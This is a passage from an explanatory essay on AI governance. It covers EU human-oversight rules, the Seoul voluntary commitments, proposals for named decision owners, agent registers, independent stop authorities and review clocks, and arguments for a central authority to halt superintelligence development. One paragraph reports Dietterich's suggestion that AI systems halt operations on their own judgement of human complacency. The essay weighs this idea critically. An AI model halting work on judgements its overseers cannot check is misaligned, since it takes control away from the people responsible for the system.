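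Even when Article 14 applies, the person with the stop button may not be paying attention, and approval fatigue is likely if they must approve actions often. Enforcement is split between national authorities and the EU's AI Office. Gardhouse and colleagues expect agents to make it harder to decide which regulator should act, and they doubt that governments have enough technical staff.

International commitments are weaker still. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks that define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The commitments are voluntary, let each company choose its own limits and set no deadline for reporting incidents.

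### Who can say no inside an AI company

Laws usually work through people inside the companies, who need the knowledge and power to act. In an early proposal, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) argued that any organisation using AI for high-risk work should become a high-reliability organisation, with its people and machines following the five high-reliability principles together. He was thinking more of users such as police forces and navies than of AI developers, although developers now use their own agents for much of their work.

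Dietterich concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot be reliable. In 15 deployments of face recognition, the South Wales police found 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were wrong. Staff at a police station could check each alarm carefully, but an officer who got the same alarm from a body camera while facing someone thought to be armed could not. Dietterich's test is useful because it covers the organisation using the software as well as the software's accuracy.

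He also suggested that AI systems should watch their human colleagues for overconfidence or complacency and halt operations when they detect either. That would let software stop operations based on judgements people may be unable to check. This is reasonable where stopping is safe, but not for a ventilator or an aircraft in flight.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask more specific questions about authority. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for letting it run? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? They accept an answer only if it contains a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a way to stop the system that someone has used or tested, though a company that has never tested a stop can still answer by admitting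 it.

A named person should own every consequential decision, and the record should show who objected beforehand and what happened to the objection. Reviewers would later judge whether the decision was reasonable given what its owner knew, since punishing every bad outcome would encourage people to avoid difficult decisions. The company could also quickly adopt a register that gives each AI agent a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions it needs and an expiry date. With 1,000 agents and a 90-day expiry, staff would have to renew about 11 agents a day, or roughly one every two days for each team. They might start renewing agents without reviewing them, so the safety office should check how many they let expire.

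Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same access as its employees, but that access doesn't include the power to halt anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent team that could block a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents operate outside a test environment. Developers would pay into a common fund, so none would pay its own supervisor, and the person who could stop the work would not report to the chief executive. This would remove much of the pressure that Boeing's unit faced.

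Even a well-designed supervisor may not use its powers. Switzerland's financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and took many measures against the bank, but it never used its strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want supervisors to record their decisions not to act as well as the stops they order.

Two published clocks record how long a developer took to build a new model and how long an independent team took to complete a review it had defined in advance. Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months, and one team needs six months to review each. After two years, the developer has finished six models and the team has reviewed three. A second team could prevent the backlog, but the developer would still finish each model's successor before the review was complete. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't treat the ratio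 of these times as a measure of safety, because a review's speed doesn't determine its quality. They want the developer to state in advance which findings it must resolve before the next step.

A single company can publish the names and the clocks without slowing down or revealing how its models work. The stop authority is harder to introduce, because a company that accepts it alone may fall behind its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues would bring it in by contract once enough developers had signed, and later by law. They list fifty older safeguards, from football referees to ship quarantines, and observe that almost all began as a single rule at a single point. The list is weak evidence that starting small works, since people mostly remember the rules that survived. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

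### The case for one strong authority

A voluntary start may be far too little if a single failure could kill millions of people. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a globally coordinated halt to the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would give AI companies no vote, on the grounds that a plan can't work if one chief executive can defeat it by refusing to take part.

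The strongest reason for a central authority is that distributed approval lets the most permissive reviewer decide for everyone. Suppose ten countries each review a dangerous model, each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving it, and a developer can release it worldwide from any country that approves it. If the countries' errors are independent, the chance that at least one approves the model is about 40%. With a single world authority that had the same error rate, the chance would be 5%. It would be lower still if each of the ten countries could veto the release worldwide, but no country can now veto what developers do in another.

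Experimentation is also less attractive when the first serious error might be impossible to recover from. The police departments Ostrom studied could learn from their neighbours' mistakes because the towns survived them.

Some American proposals would centralise power over AI in the federal government. One bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Another, from Senator Bernie Sanders, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. That power would be limited to one country, so neither bill could stop a developer abroad.

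When a strong authority fails, the failure can also affect everything it oversees at once. The FAA had legal power over the 737 MAX and an estimate of about 15 more crashes, and still waited to ground the plane. Companies seeking leniency would want to influence a body that controlled all advanced AI, as would a government seeking to keep the most powerful systems for itself. Other bodies might therefore need the right to order a stop even when the central authority wanted to continue.

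One advantage of a central halt for opaque systems is that enforcing it requires less knowledge of how the models work than deciding which of them are safe. Inspectors could count AI chips and monitor data centres. But somebody would still have to choose a limit on computing power, and countries that distrusted one another would have to admit inspectors. The authority would also have to keep lowering the limit as developers learned to train equally capable models with less.
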